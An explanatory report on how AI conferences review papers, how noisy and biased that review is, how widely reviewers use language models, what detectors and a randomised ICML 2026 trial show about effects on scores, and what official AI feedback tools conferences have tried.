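# Language models as peer reviewers at AI conferences: how they are used and whether they are fair

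## How do AI conferences choose papers, and how reliable is the choice?

Artificial intelligence (AI) conferences choose which papers to publish through peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many review because they have submitted papers of their own. Since late 2022, a growing number of them have used large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that can read a paper and write a review of it. Some conferences now also run LLMs alongside the human reviewers. Whether LLMs make the selection more or less fair depends partly on how well human reviewers chose papers without them.

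In most sciences, researchers present work at conferences, but the publication that counts is a later journal article. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), many computer science conferences review full papers instead of abstracts, the conference paper is the final publication, and researchers often rate these venues as highly as journals or higher. Three of the best known in machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They work to a fixed calendar. ICML 2026, for example, took full papers on 28 January and sent out decisions on 30 April.

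In September 2026, the programme chairs of ICLR, who run its paper selection, gave four reasons for peer review. The field needs a filter because nobody can read every paper. Authors work more carefully when they expect to be reviewed. Outsiders who cannot check the research themselves need some sign of its credibility. Institutions use publication to allocate jobs, tenure and grants. According to the chairs, reviewers judge a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a great deal of work to check, and its significance, which is a matter of the community's taste.

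### One paper's path to a decision

According to ICLR's timetable, abstracts for the 2027 conference were due by 18 September 2026 and full papers a week later, and reviews came out on 5 November. Authors submit without their names because ICLR uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Under single-blind review, reviewers would see the authors' names. When reviewing ends, ICLR publishes the author list of every paper, including the rejected ones.

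Blinding can fail. During the discussion period of ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the identities of authors, reviewers and chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR then received reports of attempted collusion, threats, and reviewers who felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers reset all scores to their pre-discussion values and gave each paper a new chair.

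Organisers may desk-reject a paper before or during review, which means rejecting it without a full review or regardless of one. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions in 2026, some for citing publications that do not exist. The organisers match the remaining papers with reviewers. In the main track of ICML 2026, 23,918 papers received 90,822 reviews, a little under four each.

Each reviewer writes an assessment, gives the paper a score and states how confident they are in it. From 2023 to 2025 ICLR's scores were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it and 8 a clear accept. The authors then reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may revise their scores. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that among papers that stayed in the process in 2025, reviewers raised 30%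 of scores and lowered 1.5%. When a paper had a single low score among higher ones, ICLR accepted it 53% of the time if the reviewer raised that score and 19% of the time if the score stayed the same. The records do not show whether the change influenced the decision or followed it.

An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare borderline cases across batches. The programme chairs make the final choice and select a small share of the accepted papers for extra prominence, as "spotlights" or as talks ("orals"). At ICLR in 2025, authors withdrew a quarter of all reviewed papers before a decision, mostly papers with low scores. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all valid submissions but 39% of those that reached a decision. Authors often send a rejected paper straight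 into the next review cycle (a round of submission, review and decision).

### More papers than reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

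ICLR had 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026. For 2027, Hiemstra (2026) gave a round figure of 60,000 in an October social media post, but this is not an official count. A public snapshot of the reviewing site on 6 November listed 40,458 papers with scores and about 2,200 more that had been withdrawn or desk-rejected. Abstracts that never became full papers may account for much of the gap between the snapshot and Hiemstra's figure. The 40,458 scored papers alone are more than double the 2026 total.

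The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ICLR enrolled 18,325 reviewers in 2025 and 21,674 in 2026, a rise of 18%, while submissions rose by 68%. Of the 2026 reviewers, 18,054 delivered a total of 76,139 reviews. For the 2027 conference, the snapshot shows 3.09 reviews per paper, down from around four in the years before. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this first round took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

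Verma describes reviewing as largely the unpaid work of graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. ICML 2026 drew its 17,886 reviewers from three groups: people whom the programme chairs recruited in advance, people whom area chairs invited for particular papers, and reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted a paper themselves. At ICLR, an author's reviewing duty depends on how many papers they submit.

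The obligation only works if at least one author of a paper is qualified to review. About a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no such author. ACL Rolling Review reviews papers for the main computational linguistics conferences, and its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Both venues have since limited what such authors may submit.

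### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested its paper selection by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees, each with its own reviewers. The organisers could then count how often the two committees reached different decisions on the same paper. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment, and Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the 2021 one.

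The 2014 experiment covered 166 papers. The average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. About half of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected. The 2021 experiment covered 882 papers that stayed in the process to the end, and the result was nearly the same, with a 49% overlap between the two lists of accepted papers. Across both acceptances and rejections, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers.

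Those two figures describe the same outcome. Suppose each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they have about half of these in common, say 11 or 12. Each committee then accepts another 11 or 12 that the other rejected, so they disagree on roughly 23 papers in 100. Committees that picked their 23 at random would disagree on about 35, and a perfectly repeatable process would produce no disagreements. The actual process was more consistent than random selection, but closer to it than to perfect repeatability.

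The two committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight. In 2021 each chose between 25 and 29 papers for a spotlight or a talk, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

Discussion seems to make reviewers of the same paper agree more with one another, but not much more with a separate group reviewing it. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of one paper rose from 0.15 before the rebuttal and discussion to 0.33 after. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between different committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

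In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS results, better papers are still much more likely to be accepted. A paper in the top 0.5% by quality gets in 98% of the time, one between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 74% of the time, and one from the bottom half gets in 5% of the time. Because the bottom half contains so many papers, it supplies about one in ten of those accepted. The researchers want conferences to adopt a different selection process, and "quality" in their model means only whatever reviewers' judgments have in common.

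### Noise and bias

This kind of disagreement is noise, meaning variation in scores that favours no group and would come out differently if the paper were reviewed again. Bias is a shift in scores that consistently favours some authors or papers for reasons other than quality. Noise and bias have different effects and remedies, and a small example shows why.

In this example, paper A comes from a famous laboratory and paper B from an unknown one, and they are equally good, meaning that a very large number of reviewers would give each an average of 6 out of 10. Three reviewers give A scores of 5, 8 and 5, an average of 6, and three others give B 7, 6 and 8, an average of 7, so B ranks higher. With six new reviewers, A might get 8, 7 and 6 and B only 4, 6 and 5, so A would rank higher. This variation from one set of reviewers to another is noise, and over 100 such pairs each laboratory's paper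 would rank higher about 50 times.

If every reviewer added 0.3 points, perhaps without noticing, to any paper from a famous laboratory, no one could spot this in a single pair, because scores from different reviewers of one paper typically differ from their average by about 1.5 points, which is close to the spread at ICLR from 2023 to 2025. Over 100 pairs, though, the famous laboratory would win about 60.

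If one score has a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two averages of three scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/3), or about 1.22. A normally distributed difference with that standard deviation and a mean of 0.3 is above zero 60% of the time. With twelve reviews per paper instead of three, the standard deviation falls to about 0.61, and the famous laboratory's paper scores higher 69% of the time. More reviews reduce the noise but not the bias, so the favoured paper scores higher more often.

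Reviews at ICLR seem to be getting noisier. The conference has never run a two-committee experiment, so Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the noise from public first-round scores. They calculated *v*, the ratio of how much reviews of the same paper vary to how much papers vary in quality. The correlation between two underlying readings of the same paper is 1/(1 + *v*). They put *v* at 2.73 in 2023 and 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

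In the researchers' simulation, which accepts papers on first-round scores alone, ICLR rejected a paper from the top tenth 13% of the time in 2023 and 25% of the time in 2027. Up to 2025, the decline seems to have happened because fewer papers stood out. Scores of 8 fell from 12.0% of the total to 7.8%, and by 2025 six scores in ten were a 5 or a 6. Careless reviewing does not appear to be the cause in those years, since the spread among reviews of the same paper shrank slightly. The researchers attribute most of the further decline in 2027 to the conference's own changes, a coarser scale with four levels and fewer reviews per paper. Scores after discussion show no such trend between 2018 and 2025, so the reliability of real decisions may have fallen less than in the simulation.

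None of these measurements can detect bias. If two committees both favor famous laboratories or polished prose, they agree more often and the process looks more reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a version of this in which reviewers responded to a paper's presentation as well as its quality. The share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept rose from 50% to 56%, but the chance of acceptance for a paper between the top 3% and the top 10% fell from 75% to 66%.

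### What a reviewer can hand to a language model

An LLM's role in this process can range from checking spelling to judging the paper. The table orders these uses by how much of the judgment the reviewer hands to the LLM.

| Use | What the LLM supplies | What the reviewer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing text | Better wording for a review the reviewer wrote | Everything of substance |
| Understanding the paper | Summaries, explanations of a method, related work | The whole assessment, though a wrong summary can mislead it |
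| Feedback on a draft review | Comments on the draft, for instance that a criticism is vague | Whether to change anything |
| Suggesting weaknesses | A list of faults or of questions for the authors | Which faults are real and how serious they are |
| Writing the review | The argument and the text | The score, and whether to submit the text |
| Giving the score | The verdict | Whether to overrule it |

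An LLM-assisted review is one that a person submits after using an LLM for any part of the work, from the wording to the verdict. An LLM-generated review is one whose text an LLM wrote, whoever submitted it. An official AI review is one that the conference's own system produces and labels as an AI review.

Conferences that allow some LLM use tend to permit help with reading or wording but not with judging. For example, the more permissive of ICML 2026's two policies let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses. This distinction is harder to keep in practice, because a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a proof may also learn that one step looks doubtful, and part of the criticism then comes from the LLM.

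## How many reviewers use language models, and does it change decisions?

About half of the reviewers who answered a survey after ICML 2026 said they had used an LLM while reviewing. A company that sells detection software estimated that LLMs had written a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews outright. The effect on scores and decisions is harder to measure. At ICLR 2024, LLM-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores, and papers that received one had a slightly better chance of acceptance. In a randomised trial at ICML 2026, allowing reviewers to use LLMs made almost no difference. The trial could have missed a small effect on scores, because many reviewers used LLMs whether or not the rules allowed it.

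### Estimating the share across a whole conference

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied reviews written for four conferences in the year or so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: NeurIPS 2023, ICLR 2024, and the 2023 editions of the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) and the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). They estimated the share of sentences that an LLM had written or substantially changed, without classifying individual sentences. Detectors that judge one text at a time make mistakes, and counting the texts they flag carries those mistakes into the total.

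The method treats a conference's reviews as a mixture of human and LLM writing. If P is the distribution of sentences that human reviewers write, Q the distribution of sentences that an LLM writes, and α the LLM's share, then the conference's sentences follow (1 − α)P + αQ. Liang and colleagues estimated P from the 2018 to 2022 ICLR reviews. To estimate Q, they had an LLM review the papers using the conference's instructions to reviewers. They then found the α that made the actual reviews of a later conference most probable.

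To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the adjectives in each sentence and left out technical terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "commendable" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 50 of every 1,000 LLM sentences. If it occurs in 6 of every 1,000 sentences at a new conference, an LLM must have written about 10% of them, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. You can't tell from this which sentences an LLM wrote, since people use the word too. The real calculation combines all the adjectives. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, "commendable" was about 10 times as common as before, "intricate" 11 times and "meticulous" 35 times.

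The researchers checked their method by mixing LLM sentences into reviews from before ChatGPT in known proportions, from 0 to 25%. Their estimates came within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS and within 2.4 for CoRL. In the real reviews, the estimated share at ICLR rose from 1.6% in 2023, when the true figure should have been near zero, to 10.6% in 2024. NeurIPS rose from 1.9% to 9.1% and CoRL from 2.4% to 6.5%. EMNLP had the highest share, 16.9%, but no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for 15 Nature group journals showed no significant rise.

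These percentages do not measure how many reviewers let an LLM judge a paper. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely changed, so proofreading alone adds little to it. When they cut human reviews down to short outlines and had an LLM expand them again, the method counted the result as LLM text. A reviewer who reached every judgment alone and had ChatGPT turn the notes into paragraphs would add to the 10.6%. The researchers say they do not believe many reviewers used ChatGPT to write whole reviews.

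The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews without "et al." (a sign that the reviewer cited other work), and in reviews where the reviewer rated their own confidence at 2 or less out of 5. It was also higher among reviewers who replied less to the authors' rebuttals. These are all correlations, and a hurried or unsure reviewer might have written a thinner review without ChatGPT too. But they suggest that reviewers who use LLMs differ from those who do not, which complicates any comparison of the two groups' scores.

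### What a detector can and cannot tell

To find out how an LLM-assisted review affects a particular paper, researchers have to label individual reviews. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on all 28,028 reviews of ICLR 2024. They counted a review as LLM-assisted if GPTZero gave less than a 50% probability that a person had written it unaided. GPTZero flagged 4,887 reviews (17.4%). It also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT's release. After subtracting these false alarms, the researchers estimated that 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews were LLM-assisted.

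They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for LLM-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. The figure also depends on the cut-off. Under a much stricter one, which counted a review only if GPTZero put the probability of unaided human writing below 5%, the share was still above 7%. Of all submissions, 49.4% had at least one flagged review. If flagged reviews had been distributed at random, the figure would have been about 52%, so LLM-assisted reviews seem to have been spread widely.

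Two years later the numbers were larger. In November 2025 the computer scientist Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis of ICLR 2026, and the detection company Pangram did the analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that LLMs had fully generated 15,899 reviews and had been used in more than half of all reviews. Pangram's software sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy LLM editing to fully generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs that year if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for the result.

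Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Its main check was to run the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022. The detector mistook about 1 in 1,000 for lightly edited text and none for fully generated text. At that rate, false alarms on purely human writing cannot explain a figure of 21%. But those reviews predate ChatGPT, so the check could not show how the detector labels a review that a person wrote and an LLM then polished.

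Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on fully generated reviews and on human reviews that an LLM had polished. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully generated reviews, GPTZero 95.8%, and Fast-DetectGPT, an openly published detector, about 70%. All the detectors often labelled the polished human reviews as LLM-written. Translation by an LLM caused similar errors, but light Grammarly-style corrections did not. Some of the 21% at ICLR 2026 are therefore probably reviews in which the opinions came from a person and the wording from an LLM.

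Detector scores are also easy to misread. Pangram's tool for whole papers splits a text into windows and reports the percentage of windows it classifies as AI-generated. When NeurIPS used it on position papers in 2026, the organisers warned that a score of 100% means that every window contains text the tool classifies as AI-generated, not that an LLM wrote all of the text.

A detector works only on the wording of a review. If a reviewer asks an LLM for a paper's weaknesses and writes them down in their own words, the text looks human, even though the LLM supplied much of the judgment. If another reviewer works out every criticism alone and has an LLM translate the review from Chinese, the text may look LLM-generated, and a detector is more likely to flag it than the first review.

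Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on reviews from ICML 2026, which banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others limited use. Pangram detected some LLM text in 48% of the reviews of papers under the ban and in 63% of the reviews of the other papers. The table lists these estimates, but they do not form a single trend because the studies counted different things.

| Conference | Estimate by | What they counted | Share |
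|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL 2023 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences an LLM wrote or substantially changed | 6.5% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Liang and colleagues | The same | 9.1% |
| EMNLP 2023 | Liang and colleagues | The same | 16.9% |
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | The same | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Russo Latona and colleagues | Reviews written with an LLM's help | At least 15.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Fully generated reviews | 21% |
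| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Reviews with any LLM text | Over half |
| ICML 2026, papers under the ban | Kim and colleagues | Reviews with any LLM text | 48% |
| ICML 2026, other papers | Kim and colleagues | Reviews with any LLM text | 63% |

None of these studies covers ICLR 2027, whose reviews came out in November 2026.

### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

ICLR publishes the reviews and scores of both accepted and rejected papers. Russo Latona and colleagues took 3,357 papers that had at least one LLM-assisted review and at least two human ones, and compared the scores that each paper received from the two kinds of review. Comparing scores for the same paper rules out the explanation that LLM users reviewed better papers. On ICLR's scale from 1 to 10, the LLM-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.19. When an LLM-assisted review and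 a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the LLM-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

The gap was widest for papers that another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score. For these papers, the score in the LLM-assisted review was 0.45 points higher than in the remaining human review, though the interval ran from 0.13 to 0.78.

To see whether LLM-assisted reviews affected decisions, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one such review with a paper that had the same number of reviews, all human, and the same scores except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an LLM-assisted 8 might be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. When several papers qualified, they picked the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. They found a partner for 2,580 of 2,619 papers.

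Papers with an LLM-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the papers they were matched with. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the gain was 4.9 points. Russo Latona and colleagues also express this 4.9-point gain as a 31.1% increase in the odds of acceptance. Human-reviewed papers in this group were accepted 73.6% of the time (odds of 2.8 to 1), and adding 4.9 points gives 78.5% (odds of 3.7 to 1). The 73.6% rate is surprisingly high for borderline papers at a conference that accepted about 30% of submissions.

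These gains are uncertain. Both have a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points for all papers and 0.6 to 9.2 for borderline ones. The average gain also looks large given how little the scores differ. Papers at ICLR 2024 had a little under four reviews each, so an extra 0.14 points on one review raises a paper's average score by less than 0.04. That can change the decision for a paper right at the threshold, but most papers are not that close. The true gain may be near the bottom of the interval, or something besides the score may contribute, such as a long, fluent review that makes a favourable case to the area chair.

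A more basic weakness is that comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. If people who use LLMs are already more lenient, perhaps because they know the topic less well and hesitate to reject, they would give higher scores even if the LLM changed only the wording. The researchers also could not observe how reviewers used LLMs, so the 0.14-point difference is an average over uses ranging from polishing a review to copying one the LLM wrote.

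LLM-written reviews also gave higher scores at ICLR 2026. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares about 9,000 fully LLM-generated reviews of papers on LLMs with about 9,000 fully human ones. The average score was 4.43 for the LLM-generated reviews and 4.13 for the human ones. The paper describes the LLM scores as 10% higher, but the difference between these rounded averages is about 7%.

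Emi, who also found higher scores the more LLM text a review contained, concludes that reviewers are letting LLMs judge papers for them. If they were only rewording their own opinions, he argues, the average scores should be equal. That would follow only if LLM users and non-users held the same opinions to begin with and reviewed equally good papers. Earlier informal analyses had found LLM reviews harsher than human ones, according to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. The post also describes a promising paper that was withdrawn by its authors after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labelled as fully generated, though many LLM reviews can be harsh even if they are generous on average.

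### The trial at ICML 2026

Researchers can remove differences between reviewers by randomly choosing who may use an LLM. ICML 2026 made this possible by running two policies at once. ICML had banned the use of LLMs in reviewing in 2025. According to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first surveyed past reviewers and received 224 replies. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing LLMs. As authors, about half would have required a ban for their own papers. About 40% said they would struggle without an LLM's help in writing, or might stop reviewing.

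Because opinion was so divided, the organisers offered a conservative policy and a permissive one. The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage, except for incidental use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy allowed help with reading and wording but not with judging. Reviewers could not ask an LLM for an outline, a draft or questions to put to the authors, and the LLM's provider could not train on the submissions. The organisers knew that allowing LLMs to polish reviews would rule out some of the tools that detect LLM text, but they allowed it because about 70% of the reviewers surveyed expected to use LLMs for polishing.

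Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 7,041 papers (29%), but they then had to be willing to follow it themselves if they reviewed for the conference. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% the permissive one and 50% accepted either. Comparing reviews under the two policies would therefore mix the effect of LLMs with differences between the people who chose each policy. Kim and colleagues instead randomised the policy within the groups that had no objection, once for papers and once for reviewers.

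The paper comparison used the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. A random tenth of them, 1,686 papers, were moved to the conservative policy, and the other 15,191 stayed under the permissive one. Papers that moved could have only conservative-policy reviewers, while the rest could have reviewers under either policy.

| Average outcome | Moved to the conservative policy (1,686 papers) | Stayed under the permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
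|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Accepted as a spotlight | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of a review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's rating of the review, standardised | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Decisions, scores and confidence were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared once Kim and colleagues accounted for length. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information, so the area chairs' higher ratings may partly reward length.

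Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who accepted either policy, and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use, to the conservative policy (1,008 reviewers) or the permissive one (912). They then compared the reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Reviewers under the permissive policy gave scores 0.002 points higher on average (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Their reviews were 199 characters longer, about 5.5%, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews the same.

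### How far reviewers followed the rules

Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group. It classified 48.2% of reviews as entirely human-written under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore reduced LLM use, but by only 12.8 percentage points, and about half of the reviews written under it still contained text that Pangram classified as LLM-generated.

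After the decisions, the organisers invited all reviewers and chairs to an anonymous survey, except the 1–2% of reviewers caught breaking the rules. About 7% of those eligible replied (1,486 people). Of respondents who reviewed under the conservative policy, 22.5% (165 of 732) said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% (155 of 425) admitted at least one use that the policy forbade.

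The forbidden uses mostly involved coming up with content for the review. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 24% had brainstormed feedback or questions with an LLM, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Many had also used LLMs in ways the policy did not mention. For example, 41% had used one to check a paper's technical correctness, which is close to evaluating the paper. When Kim and colleagues asked why, respondents described heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about which uses were acceptable. Some felt they no longer fully owned their review, and one admitted that an LLM had swayed their final judgment.

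The 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban is far below the roughly 52% of reviews in which Pangram found LLM text. Some respondents may have hidden their LLM use even though the survey was anonymous, and reviewers who broke the ban may have been less likely to respond. Reviewers with ICML's Gold award, given to the top quarter, made up 41% of those in the survey, but weighting the answers to correct for this only raised the share to 23.3%. Pangram's figure may be too high, because it may include text from tools that the ban exempted and because the reviewers in its sample had all said they were willing to use LLMs. The true rate probably lies between the two figures. ICML also hid phrases in the papers that an LLM would repeat in its output, but this method detected LLM use in only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

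Of the LLM users who answered, 76% said that using an LLM saved time and 76% said that it improved their review. In the trial, area chairs saw no difference in quality between the two randomised groups of reviewers. The groups differed little in how much they used LLMs, so this does not prove the users wrong, but reviewers are not neutral judges of their own work. Among the non-users, 62% gave the rules as a reason for not using LLMs, 22% wanted to keep their own judgment and 22% distrusted LLMs.

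Area chairs used LLMs about as often as reviewers did. Of the 160 who answered, 47% had used one for their duties, although ICML had given them no guidance on doing so. Of those who described their use, 46% had an LLM combine the views of different reviewers. The trial did not randomise area chairs, so it cannot show whether their use of LLMs affects decisions. Russo Latona and colleagues had warned about LLM use by area chairs in particular, because a paper has several reviewers but only one area chair, who writes the summary that carries the recommendation.

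### What the near-zero difference rules out

The trial measured the effect of a policy, which is smaller than the effect of using an LLM. If the permissive policy added LLM text to one review in eight and did nothing to the rest, the average difference in scores would be an eighth of the effect on the reviews that changed. Dividing the interval for that difference, −0.067 to 0.071, by the change in use, 0.128, gives an interval of −0.52 to 0.55 for the effect on those reviews. An LLM could therefore have shifted their scores by about half a point either way on the 1–6 scale, or half the step from weak reject to weak accept, without the trial detecting it.

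This division assumes that the policy affected scores only by changing which reviews contained LLM text, and that it never led anyone to use LLMs less. Many reviewers probably also used LLMs to understand papers, which leaves no trace in the text but may have affected their scores. In the survey, the gap between the policies was much wider, at 91.5% against 22.5%. If the randomised groups had differed that much, the range for the effect of any LLM use would be only about 0.1 points either way. But their gap was probably smaller, because most reviewers in the survey had a say in which policy they followed.

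The 12.8-point change is an estimate from a sample of 1,000 reviews, and the true change could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points. If it were 7 points, the range for the effect of LLM text would widen to about one point either way. The result also applies only to reviewers whose behaviour depended on the policy, not to people who would have used an LLM under any rules.

The paper comparison gives a tighter range. Pangram classified 59% of reviews as human-written for papers that moved to the conservative policy, and 37% for papers that stayed. The same division gives an effect of LLM text between about −0.1 and +0.2 points. But moving a paper also changed who reviewed it, because some conservative-policy reviewers had chosen the ban. If those reviewers were stricter or more lenient than the others, that difference could hide an effect of LLMs or look like one.

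Both ranges include the difference that Russo Latona and colleagues found, which was 0.14 points on a 1–10 scale, or about 0.08 on a 1–6 scale. Because use changed by 12.8 percentage points, a 0.08-point effect would move the average score by about 0.01, far too little for the reviewer comparison to detect. Detecting it would take about 45,000 papers, nearly twice as many as ICML 2026 received.

The ICML trial is harder to reconcile with the gain in acceptance at ICLR 2024. By Pangram's figures, a paper that stayed under the permissive policy had on average about 0.8 more reviews with LLM text than one that moved. If each such review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as at ICLR, acceptance should have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy. It was 0.5 points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference, roughly −2.7 to +1.7, excludes a 2.6-point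 gain. The interval is compatible with a gain near the bottom of the range at ICLR, so the 3.1-point estimate is probably too high, at least for reviews at ICML.

The two studies also differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap. The ICLR reviews date from late 2023 and the ICML reviews from early 2026, and LLMs changed a great deal in between. Both ICML policies forbade having an LLM write the review, so reviewers whom the permissive policy encouraged to use LLMs may mostly have polished their text, which should not change scores much. The flagged reviews at ICLR 2024 included an unknown number that an LLM had written outright. The ICML trial also balanced reviewers' traits across its groups, which the ICLR comparison could not do. If LLM users are more lenient, the difference at ICLR would appear even if LLMs did not influence anyone's score.

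### An average of zero can hide winners and losers

Suppose that using an LLM makes reviewers score a fifth of papers 0.3 points higher, perhaps because their authors write the kind of prose that LLMs favour, and the other four-fifths 0.075 points lower. The average effect would be zero, so a trial that compared only average scores would find no effect. But each review written with an LLM would still raise the favoured papers' scores by 0.375 points relative to the rest, which would be a bias.

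Kim and colleagues do not break down their results by authors' institution, country or seniority, or by paper topic. Their only breakdown of scores and decisions, in the appendix, groups 12,297 permissive-policy papers by how many of their four reviewers were under the permissive policy, from none to all four. Outcomes were similar across the groups, which supports the near-zero average effect but does not show whether some authors gained at the expense of others.

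The trial was too small to settle the matter by splitting the data by author. A fifth of the 940 papers in the reviewer comparison is 188, and with so few, the interval for the difference in scores would be more than twice as wide. After division by 0.128, it would extend about 1.2 points either way, so a bias of 0.3 points towards one group would be undetectable. Experiments that give an LLM the same paper with different author names, or in a different style, can detect much smaller biases because nothing else about the paper changes.

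## What have conferences themselves handed to language models?

Conferences have officially used LLMs to advise authors before submission, to comment on reviewers' drafts and, at AAAI, to write an extra review of every paper. None of these conferences had the LLM score papers or decide whether to accept them. ICLR tested LLM feedback to reviewers in a randomised trial. The feedback led to longer and more specific reviews but had no clear effect on scores or acceptance. AAAI gave every paper an AI review in its 2026 pilot, so it had no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed any decisions.

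### Private feedback for authors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on its Gemini models, gives authors comments on a draft before they submit it, and only they see the comments. Google first tried it at the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a conference whose papers consist largely of proofs. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) explain in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that the tool follows several lines of reasoning about a paper and combines them before it answers. Authors received a summary of their paper, a list of possible mistakes and a list of typos. One team learned of a simple bug that they had overlooked for months and that invalidated their whole proof.

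Over 100 people answered the STOC survey. Of those who let Google publish their answers, 97% found the feedback helpful and 81% said it made their paper clearer. The tool sometimes misread complex notation and figures.

In January 2026 PAT, an AI paper assistant, commented on about 4,500 papers intended for ICML, taking half an hour per paper on average. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 73.3% of the 869 survey respondents rated the feedback very or mostly helpful. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experiments said it had led them to run new ones.

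The 869 responses cover at most a fifth of the papers, and authors who got useful comments may have been more likely to reply. There was also no comparison group, so some of those authors might have found the gaps or run the experiments anyway. Jayaram and colleagues, who work at Google or were ICML's programme chairs, suggest that such feedback makes acceptance more likely, but they report no acceptance rates.

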